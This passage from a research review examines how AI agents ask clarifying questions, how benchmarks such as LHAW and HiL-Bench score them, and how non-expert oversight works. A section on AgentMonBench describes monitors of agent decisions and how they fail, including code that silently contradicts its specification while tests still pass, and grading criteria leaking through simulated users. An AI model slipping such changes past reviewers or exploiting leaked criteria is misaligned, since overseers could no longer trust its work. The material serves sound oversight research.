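Suppose the shares of the 20 sampled summaries were also the chances that the product manager wants each type: 50 per cent for the directors' memo, 30 per cent for the research team's report and 20 per cent for the slides. The entropy is again 1.49 bits. Asking who the summary is for would identify the right document and gain all 1.49 bits. Asking only whether it is for the directors gains 1 bit on average, because a "no" still leaves two possibilities. Asking whether to number the headings gains nothing, since the answer doesn't help to choose between the three documents.

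With a real request nobody can list every possible intent and its probability. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this by training on tasks whose goal, G, is already written down. They measure how much more probable the text of that goal becomes, according to the model, once it has seen a question Q and its answer A:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

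Here x is the conversation so far and L is the length of the goal in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A question that makes the goal more probable earns a positive reward, a distracting one earns a negative reward, and asking nothing earns zero. The simulated user gives information only in reply to specific questions, so the model can't earn a reward by asking for "more details". Because the reward is an average over the goal's tokens, a short requirement such as "no names" probably has little effect on the reward when the goal is long, however important the requirement is.

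Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent doing customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Across five agents, they report that average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, though their figures for the two kinds of task imply 27.0. A larger model without this training, Qwen3-8B, slightly lowered average success when it asked the questions. In tests with one agent, the trained model asked 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training.

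The improvement is small partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks with vague requests, 17.8 per cent with the trained model's help, and 18 per cent when it had the user's full intent from the start. Asking therefore achieved nearly all the improvement that full information could provide. Better questions wouldn't prevent the remaining failures, which had other causes.

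The reward in Deng and colleagues' method doesn't specify which requests are unclear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add this information with a method called CIGAsk, which has separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. The reward for how to ask is the increase in the probability of the correct answer when the model sees the user's reply. The reward for when to ask is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request, and 0 for answering a clear request directly.

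The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model mainly on short questions about financial tables. One user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, received little more than the original question in reply, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

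| Training | Asked on ambiguous questions, % | Asked on clear questions, % | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |
| Only the reward for how to ask | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |

All four versions also had a reward for correct answers. The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the increase in questions. The reward for how to ask made the replies more useful, and answers that followed a question scored 0.77 with it and 0.70 without it. Each version had only one training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

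The trained model still asks too much for everyday use. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so at the rates in the first row, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would be about requests that were already clear. That share would be higher if ambiguous requests were rarer.

The two methods also differ in which model calculates the reward. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, while Li and colleagues use a fixed copy from before this training. When Li and colleagues switched to the model in training, it asked for clarification on only 23 per cent of ambiguous questions. Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily without a fixed copy, so the problem may depend on the task or on the rest of the method.

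Both methods need a written goal or correct answer for every training example, and a simulated user who answers accurately. Li and colleagues' method also needs each example to be labeled as ambiguous or not. The model therefore gets no practice with people who haven't yet decided what they want, which is also a limit of the tests with simulated users.

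## How should a test be scored when the model may ask questions?

Suppose two AI systems receive the product manager's request to summarise the 40 interviews. One asks who will be at the meeting, learns that the meeting is for the directors, and writes a clumsy one-page memo. The other asks nothing and writes an excellent thematic report. A test that scores both against what the directors need will rank the clumsy memo higher. But the system that wrote it had information the other lacked, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better at summarising interviews.

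Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants to know which system summarises interviews better should give both the full request. Someone choosing an assistant for vague requests should treat finding out about the directors as part of the job, but should also count the time the manager spends answering.

A test of the second kind should score the finished work, since LLM judges tend to mark down a reply that asks for clarification. But good finished work doesn't prove that the agent knew what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites using a first-person view of the user's surroundings, and it reviews 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least two items were still plausible, and it had received a clarifying reply in only three.

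### The arms of a fair test

A researcher can find out where a higher score comes from by running the same tasks under several conditions, or arms. The scores below are invented examples for a set of 100 requests like the manager's.

| Arm | Acceptable results, % |
|---|---|
| Full instruction | 82 |
| Vague instruction, no questions allowed | 40 |
| Vague instruction, questions get uninformative replies | 46 |
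| Vague instruction, questions get real answers | 70 |

Letting the agent ask questions raises its score by 30 points, from 40 to 70. Six of those points appear even when the replies contain no information, and the answers account for the other 24. The six points might come from the instruction that allows questions, since it also implies that something could be missing. That may lead the agent to work more carefully or cover several interpretations of the task.

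The uninformative reply needs careful wording. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" to any question its hidden intent doesn't cover. If the manager's simulated user said this about the audience, the agent would wrongly conclude that the audience doesn't matter, which could make its work worse. Replying "I can't say, use your own judgement" would reveal less about whether the audience matters.

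The agent still falls 12 points short of its score with full instructions. It may have failed to ask about something, or asked and then used the answer badly. A fifth arm can distinguish these by supplying the missing details whether or not the agent asks, as Gulati and colleagues did in their experiment on timing. If the agent scores 80 per cent in that arm, its main weakness is in asking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single arm by reporting the share of an agent's questions that were the right ones, and the share that were right and also led to progress on the task.

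### LHAW

LHAW, published in February 2026 by Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, has three of these arms but not the one with uninformative replies. It takes complete tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro and deletes one or two details of each task's goal, constraints, inputs or context. One task told the agent to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet. The vague version named the same files and spreadsheet but didn't mention the calculation.

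They then ran agents several times on each vague version and compared which of the task's checkpoints each run had passed.

| Class | What happened without the missing detail | Versions in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently | 94 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded in the same way | 70 |

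This makes 285 versions. Pu and colleagues discarded versions that had become a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has done exactly what the request says.

Agents could use a tool to ask a simulated user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user and was given the full request and the deleted details. The table shows the results on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

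| Model | Full instruction, % | Vague, no questions, % | Vague, with questions, % | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 0.15 |

One of the appendix tables gives Gemini 3 Pro's gain as 31 points, but its results for the three classes of task add up to the 26 shown here.

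Most of the improvement came from outcome-critical tasks, where success rose from 8–14 per cent to 52–76 per cent. On benign tasks, the average change across the five models was zero. This pattern is consistent with the answers causing the gains, but the models already solved 94 per cent of the benign tasks and had little room to improve.

Gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany and −1 to 22 on SWE-Bench Pro. One SWE-Bench Pro result shows why the missing arm matters. Gemini 3 Flash's average checkpoint score was 7 points higher when the tool was available, but the model asked no questions, so answers can't explain the difference. It may be due to chance or to a note that came with the tool. The note told the agent that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

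The way Pu and colleagues chose the tasks can also create apparent gains. Without questions, GPT-5.2 failed every outcome-critical task on SWE-Bench Pro and passed all the others. The definitions require this split, so Pu and colleagues probably used those same runs to sort the tasks. Other models passed 26 to 45 per cent of the outcome-critical tasks without help. GPT-5.2 might also have passed some on a second try, so part of its 22-point gain may come from the extra attempt.

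The perfect scores with full instructions have a similar cause. Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved. They applied the same kind of rule to SWE-Bench Pro, but the three models used there scored 88 to 96 per cent with full instructions, presumably because those scores come from new runs. In a fair test, researchers would choose the tasks first and then do new runs for every condition.

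### Points gained per question

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas. Over 300 runs each, GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions, or 15 for each extra task it solved, while Sonnet asked 186, or about six for each. The last column of the table divides each model's gain by the total number of questions it asked.

The ratio works for these two models because they gained the same amount. When gains differ, it can favour a model that rarely asks. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio, 0.24, but gained only 4.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points with a ratio of 0.08. A model that asked one question in the whole test and solved one more task as a result would have a ratio of 1, better than any of these.

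Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when it believes the user is busy. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either sitting with it and waiting to answer, doing other work but available, or a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Gains here are increases in the average checkpoint score, which was 39.3 without questions.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained | Points gained per question |
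|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |

The agent sensibly adjusted how often it asked questions. It asked about once per run when an outcome-critical detail was missing and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times per run on benign tasks for the executive. The top two rows have the same ratio, although the agent gained 6.6 more points in one than in the other. The averages also don't show how little the later questions achieved. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about one point for every nine extra questions, while going from 186 to 266 added one for every 35.

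### HiL-Bench

In LHAW, the number of questions an agent asks doesn't affect whether it passes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, introduces a score that falls when an agent asks needless questions or fails to ask necessary ones.

Their 300 tasks involve repairing software or writing database queries. Each has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't work out for itself. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define "quick". Many blockers become visible only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it could see only the request.

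A language model compares each question with a list of the blockers. If the question targets one, the agent gets the answer, and otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". Like Ning and colleagues in iPrefBench, the researchers measure precision and recall, here for questions about blockers. The main score, Ask-F1, combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

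An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

| Model | Queries: solved with full information, % | Queries: solved when it had to ask, % | Queries: Ask-F1, % | Software: solved with full information, % | Software: solved when it had to ask, % | Software: Ask-F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
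| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

These models solved very few tasks when they had to decide what to ask, but the drop exaggerates their weakness because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in only 41 per cent of its attempts.

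Newer models do much better. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads HiL-Bench with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. These scores are probably percentages of tasks solved, since an earlier version of the leaderboard ranked models that way.

A good Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee good work. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most. Scale Labs' explanation of the leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compares Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, which each solved about 20 per cent of all tasks despite Ask-F1 scores of 43 and 30 per cent respectively. Gemini found more of the blockers, but finding most of them isn't enough to pass a task.

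Ask-F1 also penalizes needless questions. On a task with four blockers, an agent that finds all four and asks one needless question scores 89 per cent, while an agent that finds three and asks nothing else scores 86. The scores are almost the same, but only the first agent can pass the task.

Trinh and colleagues used quite different weights when they trained a model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each needless one, and received a further reward for the share of blockers it found. In the same four-blocker task, missing a blocker lowers the reward by 0.55, more than five times as much as asking a needless question. The trained model had a higher Ask-F1 and success rate, but the results don't show which set of weights is closer to what users want.

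### Subtracting a price for each question

A more transparent method is to state the price openly and subtract it:

score = success rate − price × average questions per task

Suppose agent A succeeds on 74 per cent of tasks and asks 1.6 questions per task, while agent B succeeds on 71 per cent and asks 0.8.

| Price per question, points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
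| 3.75 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

Agent A's success rate is 3 points higher, but it asks 0.8 more questions, so the two agents tie when the penalty is 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 points per question. Agent A scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and agent B if it is larger. Publishing this break-even penalty lets readers compare it with the penalty they would choose.

The same calculation can be applied to LHAW. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 solved three more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but asked about 300 more questions, or roughly 100 for each extra task. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many questions, so it scores higher than GPT-5.2 whatever the penalty per question. These counts cover three attempts per task, whereas a real user would normally go through only one.

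*PACT* (2026), which studies robots that help people with household and other tasks over time, also penalizes questions in its score. When two methods help equally well, the one that asks less scores higher. Pu and colleagues leave the size of the penalty for a question to future work.

### Who should set the price

The price should come from the people who answer the questions and bear the consequences of bad work, because it depends on how those two costs compare:

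price in points = 100 × cost of answering one question / cost of a failed task

If a question takes two minutes of the manager's time and a wrong summary takes her 40 minutes to fix, the penalty per question should be 5 points, and she should choose agent B. If a wrong summary would instead waste four hours of the directors' time, the penalty should be 0.8 points, and she should choose agent A. A benchmark's designers can't know which case applies, and a developer who sets the penalty after seeing the results can make its own model win. When there is no particular user to ask, the designers can set the penalty in advance or report the ranking at several penalties.

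Applying the same penalty to every question is still a simplification. *Asking What Matters* notes that a question about the internal state of a cache manager may target useful information, but most users couldn't answer it. Such a question takes up their time without helping the agent. Agents can also put several questions in one message. An LLM judge found fault with the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97 per cent of the LHAW runs where the model asked any, mostly because it bundled them together. If a test penalizes each message, it understates the burden of bundled questions. HiL-Bench avoids this by letting each question resolve at most one blocker.

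Some questions save work, which the success rate doesn't measure. When Deng and colleagues allowed up to two questions per task, the total number of steps fell from 24.2 to 22.1, although the agent didn't succeed more often. A higher limit raised success from about 15 per cent to over 21 per cent, but beyond 16 questions the steps increased again with no further gain in success. Questions may also affect what users do afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions reported less need to double-check the response. Checking less saves them time if the work is right, but makes a mistake more harmful if it isn't.

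### When the answers give away the grading criteria

The simulated user's answer to a question can reveal both what the user wants and how the test will grade the work. In one LHAW task, the full request is to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet "skyblue (#87CEEB)". A real user who left out the colour would probably say "light blue" if asked. The simulated user has instructions to give exact values from the full request, so it can supply the code. If the grader accepts only that code, an agent that chose a slightly different blue without asking would fail, even though most users would be equally happy with either.

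The problem is worse when the simulated user knows things the real one wouldn't. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user knew which files needed changing, but people who report a fault often don't. Suppose the rubric for the interview summary gives a mark for reporting that 14 of the 40 customers complained about pricing. If the simulated user can see the rubric and the AI system asks what the summary should include, the simulated user may reveal a finding that the system was supposed to get from the transcripts. The simulated user should know only what the manager knew when she made the request, such as that she wants the main complaints with a count for each.

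HiL-Bench has several rules to stop answers from leaking. The answer to a blocker can't appear in the files the agent sees, and the researchers compressed each software project's history so that agents couldn't find the original solution in it. Broad questions get the "irrelevant question" reply. Under these rules, an agent sometimes loses marks for a good question, because the model that matches questions to blockers misses about 9 per cent of the relevant ones.

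The arm with full instructions provides a partial check for leaks, because an agent that asks questions shouldn't normally do better than one that had the complete request from the start. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 91 per cent when asking questions and 88 per cent with full instructions. But the simulated user saw only the original request, so chance and the way the tasks were sorted are likelier explanations than a leak.

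A researcher can also score two sets of criteria separately. For the manager's memo, one set would cover what the answers revealed, such as the length and the recommendation. The other would cover what no answer should help with, such as whether the quotations are accurate and the complaints are counted correctly. If asking questions improves only the first set, the system learned which document to write but did not analyse the interviews any better. If the count of pricing complaints improves too, the researcher should check whether one of the answers contained the number.

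## Do clarifying questions help a non-expert overseer get the intended result?

Simple, structured questions can get more of a non-expert's requirements into the plan for a piece of work, but open conversation has sometimes done worse than asking no questions. There is much less evidence that answering questions helps people judge the finished work.

The main experiment comes from *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, published in February 2026. It uses the sandwiching design, but only the non-expert knows what the result should be. The non-expert wants a website, and the model can plan one in a requirements document, which lists what the software should do. An evaluator in the expert's role then scores the document against what the non-expert wanted. The researchers scored this document rather than a whole website because a website takes much longer to check, and programming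 faults can look like misunderstandings of what the non-expert wanted.

### A tree of multiple-choice questions

The user starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system then works through five steps:

1. It draws up a tree of topics with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed, business rules, and user experience. Each branch divides into smaller topics.
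2. It takes the next unfinished topic, completing one branch before starting another, and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers and adds them to a running list of preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit that list, then returns to step 2.
5. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the list.

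For the 40 interviews, such a system might first ask the product manager, "Who will be at the meeting?" If she picks the directors, it can drop its questions about themes and ask which decision the directors have to make. She only has to choose between options, which is easier than describing a good memo.

To create hidden intents, the researchers collected the components of existing websites and public information about them. A language model turned this material into a full requirements document for each site. The test used 37 of these projects. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, played the non-expert and answered from the full document. An LLM judge then calculated:

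alignment score = requirements met / requirements in the hidden intent

One request was for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads. The user-experience part of the hidden intent had nine requirements. The finished document met four, half met three and missed two, so it scored 5.5 / 9 = 0.61. (The paper's formula allows only full marks or none, but its examples include half marks.) A non-expert would be unlikely to think of the two it missed, which were a way for other programs to connect to the tool and a command-line version.

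### The whole comparison

The researchers compared the question tree with free-form dialogue between the model and the simulated user, and with each company's own coding tool, which wrote the document directly from the request.

| Model | Coding tool, no dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Question tree | Tree against tool | Tree against dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | +39% | +33% |
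| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | +4% | +9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | +19% | +54% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 54 per cent, the largest in these six comparisons. The question tree did best with all three models, but its lead over Claude's coding tool was only 0.021, which could easily be due to chance with 37 projects.

The overall scores also don't quite match the scores for the document's five parts. For Gemini, the simple averages of the five parts are 0.403 with dialogue and 0.528 with the tree, a gain of 31 per cent. No fixed weighting of the parts would explain the discrepancy, because with GPT-5 dialogue beat the coding tool by at least 0.033 on every part but by only 0.022 overall. On simple averages, the tree still comes first with every model, by 11 to 31 per cent over dialogue and by 3 to 39 per cent over the coding tools.

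### Why talking might do worse than not asking

With Claude and Gemini, free-form dialogue scored below the coding tool that asked no questions. With both models, dialogue did better than the tool on the product overview but worse on the other four parts. The conversations may have covered the site's general purpose and ended before they reached the details. A model that then writes mainly about what it discussed will leave out standard features that a coding tool would include by default. Such omissions lower the alignment score but unwanted extras do not, so a long document full of guesses can score well.

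Open questions may also get poor answers from a non-expert. If the system asks how the site should handle heavy traffic, the user may say something vague that the model then treats as a firm requirement. The researchers warn that accumulating preferences could amplify an early misunderstanding.

But the questions may not be to blame. Coding tools come with their own instructions for planning software, so the two conditions differ in more than the dialogue. *Ambig-SWE* tested agents in the same setup with and without a user to question, and the answers helped every model.

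The tree's advantage is just as hard to attribute to the user's answers. The judge marks the document under the same five headings as the tree's branches, so the tree steers the model towards everything the judge will look for. A model could work through the same tree and answer its own questions. Comparing its score with the score when a user answers would show how much the user contributes. In tests of parts of the method with GPT-5, closed questions without the tree's updates improved the core functions part by 4.7 per cent over free-form dialogue, and also having a smaller model update the tree improved it by 11.7 per cent. Both versions included the user's answers, so these results don't show how much the answers contributed.

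### One human user and some finished websites

The researchers also hired one non-expert to work with GPT-5 on ten projects, and supplied the requirements themselves. After every three topics, GPT-5 wrote a document from the preferences collected so far, and the scores rose as the conversations went on. This shows that a person can use the system, but not that it works better than talking freely, because the person didn't try any other method and a document based on more material will usually meet more requirements.

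In the project on website speed, the system asked this person how sensitive the alerts should be, what "slow" should mean and which regions to cover. The person asked for global coverage and answered "recommended" to the other two questions. The recommended answer on "slow" was "Not sure", which left the system to choose the measure. Answering "recommended" is sensible for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it gives the model no information about what they want, so the model's own default goes into the document.

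All the other conversations used simulated users. To check the simulation, the researchers gave people the hidden intent and an unfinished conversation, and asked them to answer the next question. People gave the same answer in 72 per cent of cases, so even a complete written intent didn't always settle what the user would choose. When people agreed, the simulated user, DeepSeek-R1, matched them 68 per cent of the time.

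The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from documents written without any dialogue and from documents written with the question tree. The first set of websites had an alignment score of 0.338 and the second had 0.656. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the websites, but the researchers report that human judges, who scored only the sites that ran successfully, favoured the question tree too. The researchers didn't build websites from the free-form dialogues.

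The hidden intents are a bigger problem than the judging. One user asks for a site where people without technical skills can find, preview and easily use attractive website templates. The hidden intent describes an existing site with more than 300 templates for WordPress, a publishing system, and filters for two named page-building tools. Someone who typed that request might be happy with a site unrelated to WordPress, but a document describing one would lose marks.

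In the main comparison, a language model also replaces the human expert of the original design as evaluator, using a checklist that another model wrote. Three LLM judges agreed with one another 87 to 90 per cent of the time, and people considered only 0.5 per cent of the checklist items unreasonable, but neither check compares the judge's scores with an expert's. In the abstract, the non-experts' documents are described as "expert-level", but no expert wrote a document or answered the questions for comparison. Even at the best average score, 0.670, about a third of the intended requirements were missing.

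### Training on "don't care"

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour, to train a smaller model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) to ask better questions. The simplest reward needs only the user's replies:

user reward = −("don't care" answers / all answers)

A model gets a higher reward for asking about things the user cares about. A developer could apply this reward to ordinary conversations, where nobody has written down the correct result. A stronger version adds two rewards that use the hidden intent. One measures whether the answers on each topic bring the preferences closer to that intent, and the other is the finished document's alignment score.

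| Training | Score in the training setup | Score with GPT-5 writing the document |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 0.616 |
| User reward only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User reward and hidden intent | 0.559 | 0.659 |

The researchers call the result from user feedback alone exciting, but the gains are only 0.004 and 0.013. Training covered the first two parts of the document. On the other three, the user-feedback reward lowered the average score from 0.500 to 0.487 in the training setup and raised it from 0.606 to 0.614 with GPT-5. The reward also doesn't penalize "don't know" answers, so the model can keep asking questions that the user doesn't understand. Most of the improvement came from rewards that require a written statement of intent, which real users seldom have.

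### Showing the overseer what the agent decided

An agent can also do the work first and let another model point out the choices it made for the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench for models in this role, which they call monitors. A monitor has to find decisions that the user should check and identify the evidence for them. The benchmark has three parts, with 100 examples each:

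- SpecGAP removes several requirements from the description of a software project, usually four or five. The monitor sees the shortened description and the finished code, and looks for important behaviour that the description no longer specifies. If the description doesn't say how to score unanswered questions in a test, for example, the programmer's choice could change which model ranks first.
- SilentSwap leaves the description intact but makes five changes to the code that contradict it. The project's existing tests still pass. One such change would accept answers that are similar in meaning where the description requires an exact match.
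- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

FeedbackTrace takes its answers from what real users said they wanted, which makes them more realistic than answers based on an intent written by a model. But it can include only decisions that users noticed and complained about.

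Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, with the original material and with an "evidence graph", which groups related pieces of code or steps of a session and links them. Every example in the main test contained something to find, but the monitors still struggled. On FeedbackTrace, the highest average score for describing the right decision was 0.518 out of 1.

A separate test measured false alarms. Three monitors each classified 100 examples by whether the user needed to check anything, which was true of half of them. Each cell below gives the percentage of real cases detected, followed by the percentage of false alarms.

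| Monitor and material | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original | 64 / 28 | 84 / 52 | 90 / 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 76 / 22 | 86 / 58 | 94 / 84 |
| Kimi K3, original | 76 / 22 | 86 / 38 | 50 / 40 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 84 / 20 | 88 / 22 | 58 / 30 |
| GLM-5.3, original | 70 / 24 | 72 / 24 | 46 / 36 |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 80 / 16 | 76 / 12 | 54 / 16 |

The graph raised detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. Detection was good for code that contradicts a written description, but real sessions were much harder. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 94 per cent of the decisions in real sessions, but only because it raised an alarm almost every time. GLM-5.3 was best at distinguishing sessions that contained a decision worth checking from those that didn't. But if only one session in ten contained such a decision, nearly three-quarters of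 its alarms would be false, and a busy overseer might soon stop reading them.

Giving the monitors more evidence probably won't solve this. Sun and colleagues examined these three monitors' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the monitors could see the relevant steps every time. They may often fail because they don't know what the user cares about, which the session doesn't always reveal.

They also added the evidence graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as part of a review procedure that specifies what the agent should check and when. They ran each of five research tasks once with the procedure and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether to favour accuracy or recall, the share of true cases the classifier finds. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00, and the other had 0.80 and 0.33. Without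 the review, Codex chose accuracy and mentioned this assumption in its final report. With it, Codex first asked the user, who also chose accuracy. The question didn't change the decision, but it would have if the user had needed to catch every true case.

Five pairs of runs can only illustrate the idea, and they don't separate the graph's effect from the effect of the checklists and prompts around it. The benchmark tests the monitors, so it doesn't measure whether people who read the monitors' alerts make better decisions about the work.

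### Planning with the agent first

Some developers already clarify part of their intent by drafting a plan with the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. The developers described discussing the design with the agent, asking it to justify its choices, and sometimes writing a piece of the code themselves to show what they meant. They also divided the work into small tasks they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one place and a conflicting one hours later.

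The developers put in this effort partly to reduce reviewing and repairs later, but they found it hard to know how much to spell out. One told the agent to use the programming language Python, even though that seemed obvious. Another described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent built exactly that route, when a good solution would have let the user set the length of the stop.

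During the final review, several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Others relied on the tests passing. A plan is much easier to read than code, but reading it instead of the code works only if the agent followed the plan. The code in SilentSwap passes its tests but contradicts its description, so a developer who relied on either would miss the changes.

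Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't check the developers' code, so the interviews can't show whether planning together led to better software or better reviews. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

### What happens to the verdict

*Is That Clear?* measured whether people accepted or rejected the result. Its 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with a list of firm requirements. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half answered none. Each person saw one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

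| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged, % | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged, % | 39 | 52 |
| Average time reading the reply, seconds | 81 | 55 |

The clarifying questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty replies. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people got little or no better at telling correct replies from faulty ones. The effect on the share of right verdicts therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. In this study, two-thirds of the replies were faulty, and the share of right verdicts fell from 61 to 57 per cent. If the assistant were right nine times out of ten, the same acceptance rates would raise that share from 61 to 73 per cent.

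Even that increase wouldn't necessarily mean that questions improved the overseer's judgment. Without questions, the assistant picked the user's preferences at random, so some people had good reason to ask for changes to a reply that met every requirement. When the assistant asked first, its replies suited people better, so they had less to object to. The website experiment and the coding studies can't show that questions improve judgment either, because they scored only the work.

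The faults people missed were often close to what they had just discussed. For the smart lock, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend one that suited this preference but would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60 per cent of faulty replies when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the topic was settled, or liked seeing their own choice in the reply, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

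The replies were only about 200 words long, and the decision had no real consequences, so people might check a long report or important software differently. But if they behave the same way, the manager who has just told the AI system that her memo is for the directors may be less likely to notice a mistake in the recommendation to them than a mistake in a quotation the system never asked about.

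## Will oversight be limited by unsettled intent or by the difficulty of checking?

We can't tell from existing experiments whether unsettled intent or the difficulty of checking will limit oversight. In experiments that measure how well people check AI work, researchers set the intent in advance. In those that track how people's intent changes, they don't measure how many faults people miss.

Suppose the product manager accepts the memo on the 40 interviews and later regrets it. Perhaps she hadn't worked out what she wanted, and realised that the memo should have covered the cost of dropping the feature only when the directors asked about it. Or perhaps the memo said that 14 customers had complained about pricing when 24 had, and she wanted a correct count but couldn't tell that this one was wrong. As AI systems take on larger tasks, either kind of failure could become the main limit on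 oversight.

### People who work out what they want as they go

People may have no complete intent for an AI system to discover. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic, a psychologist, quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because people construct their preferences when asked about them.

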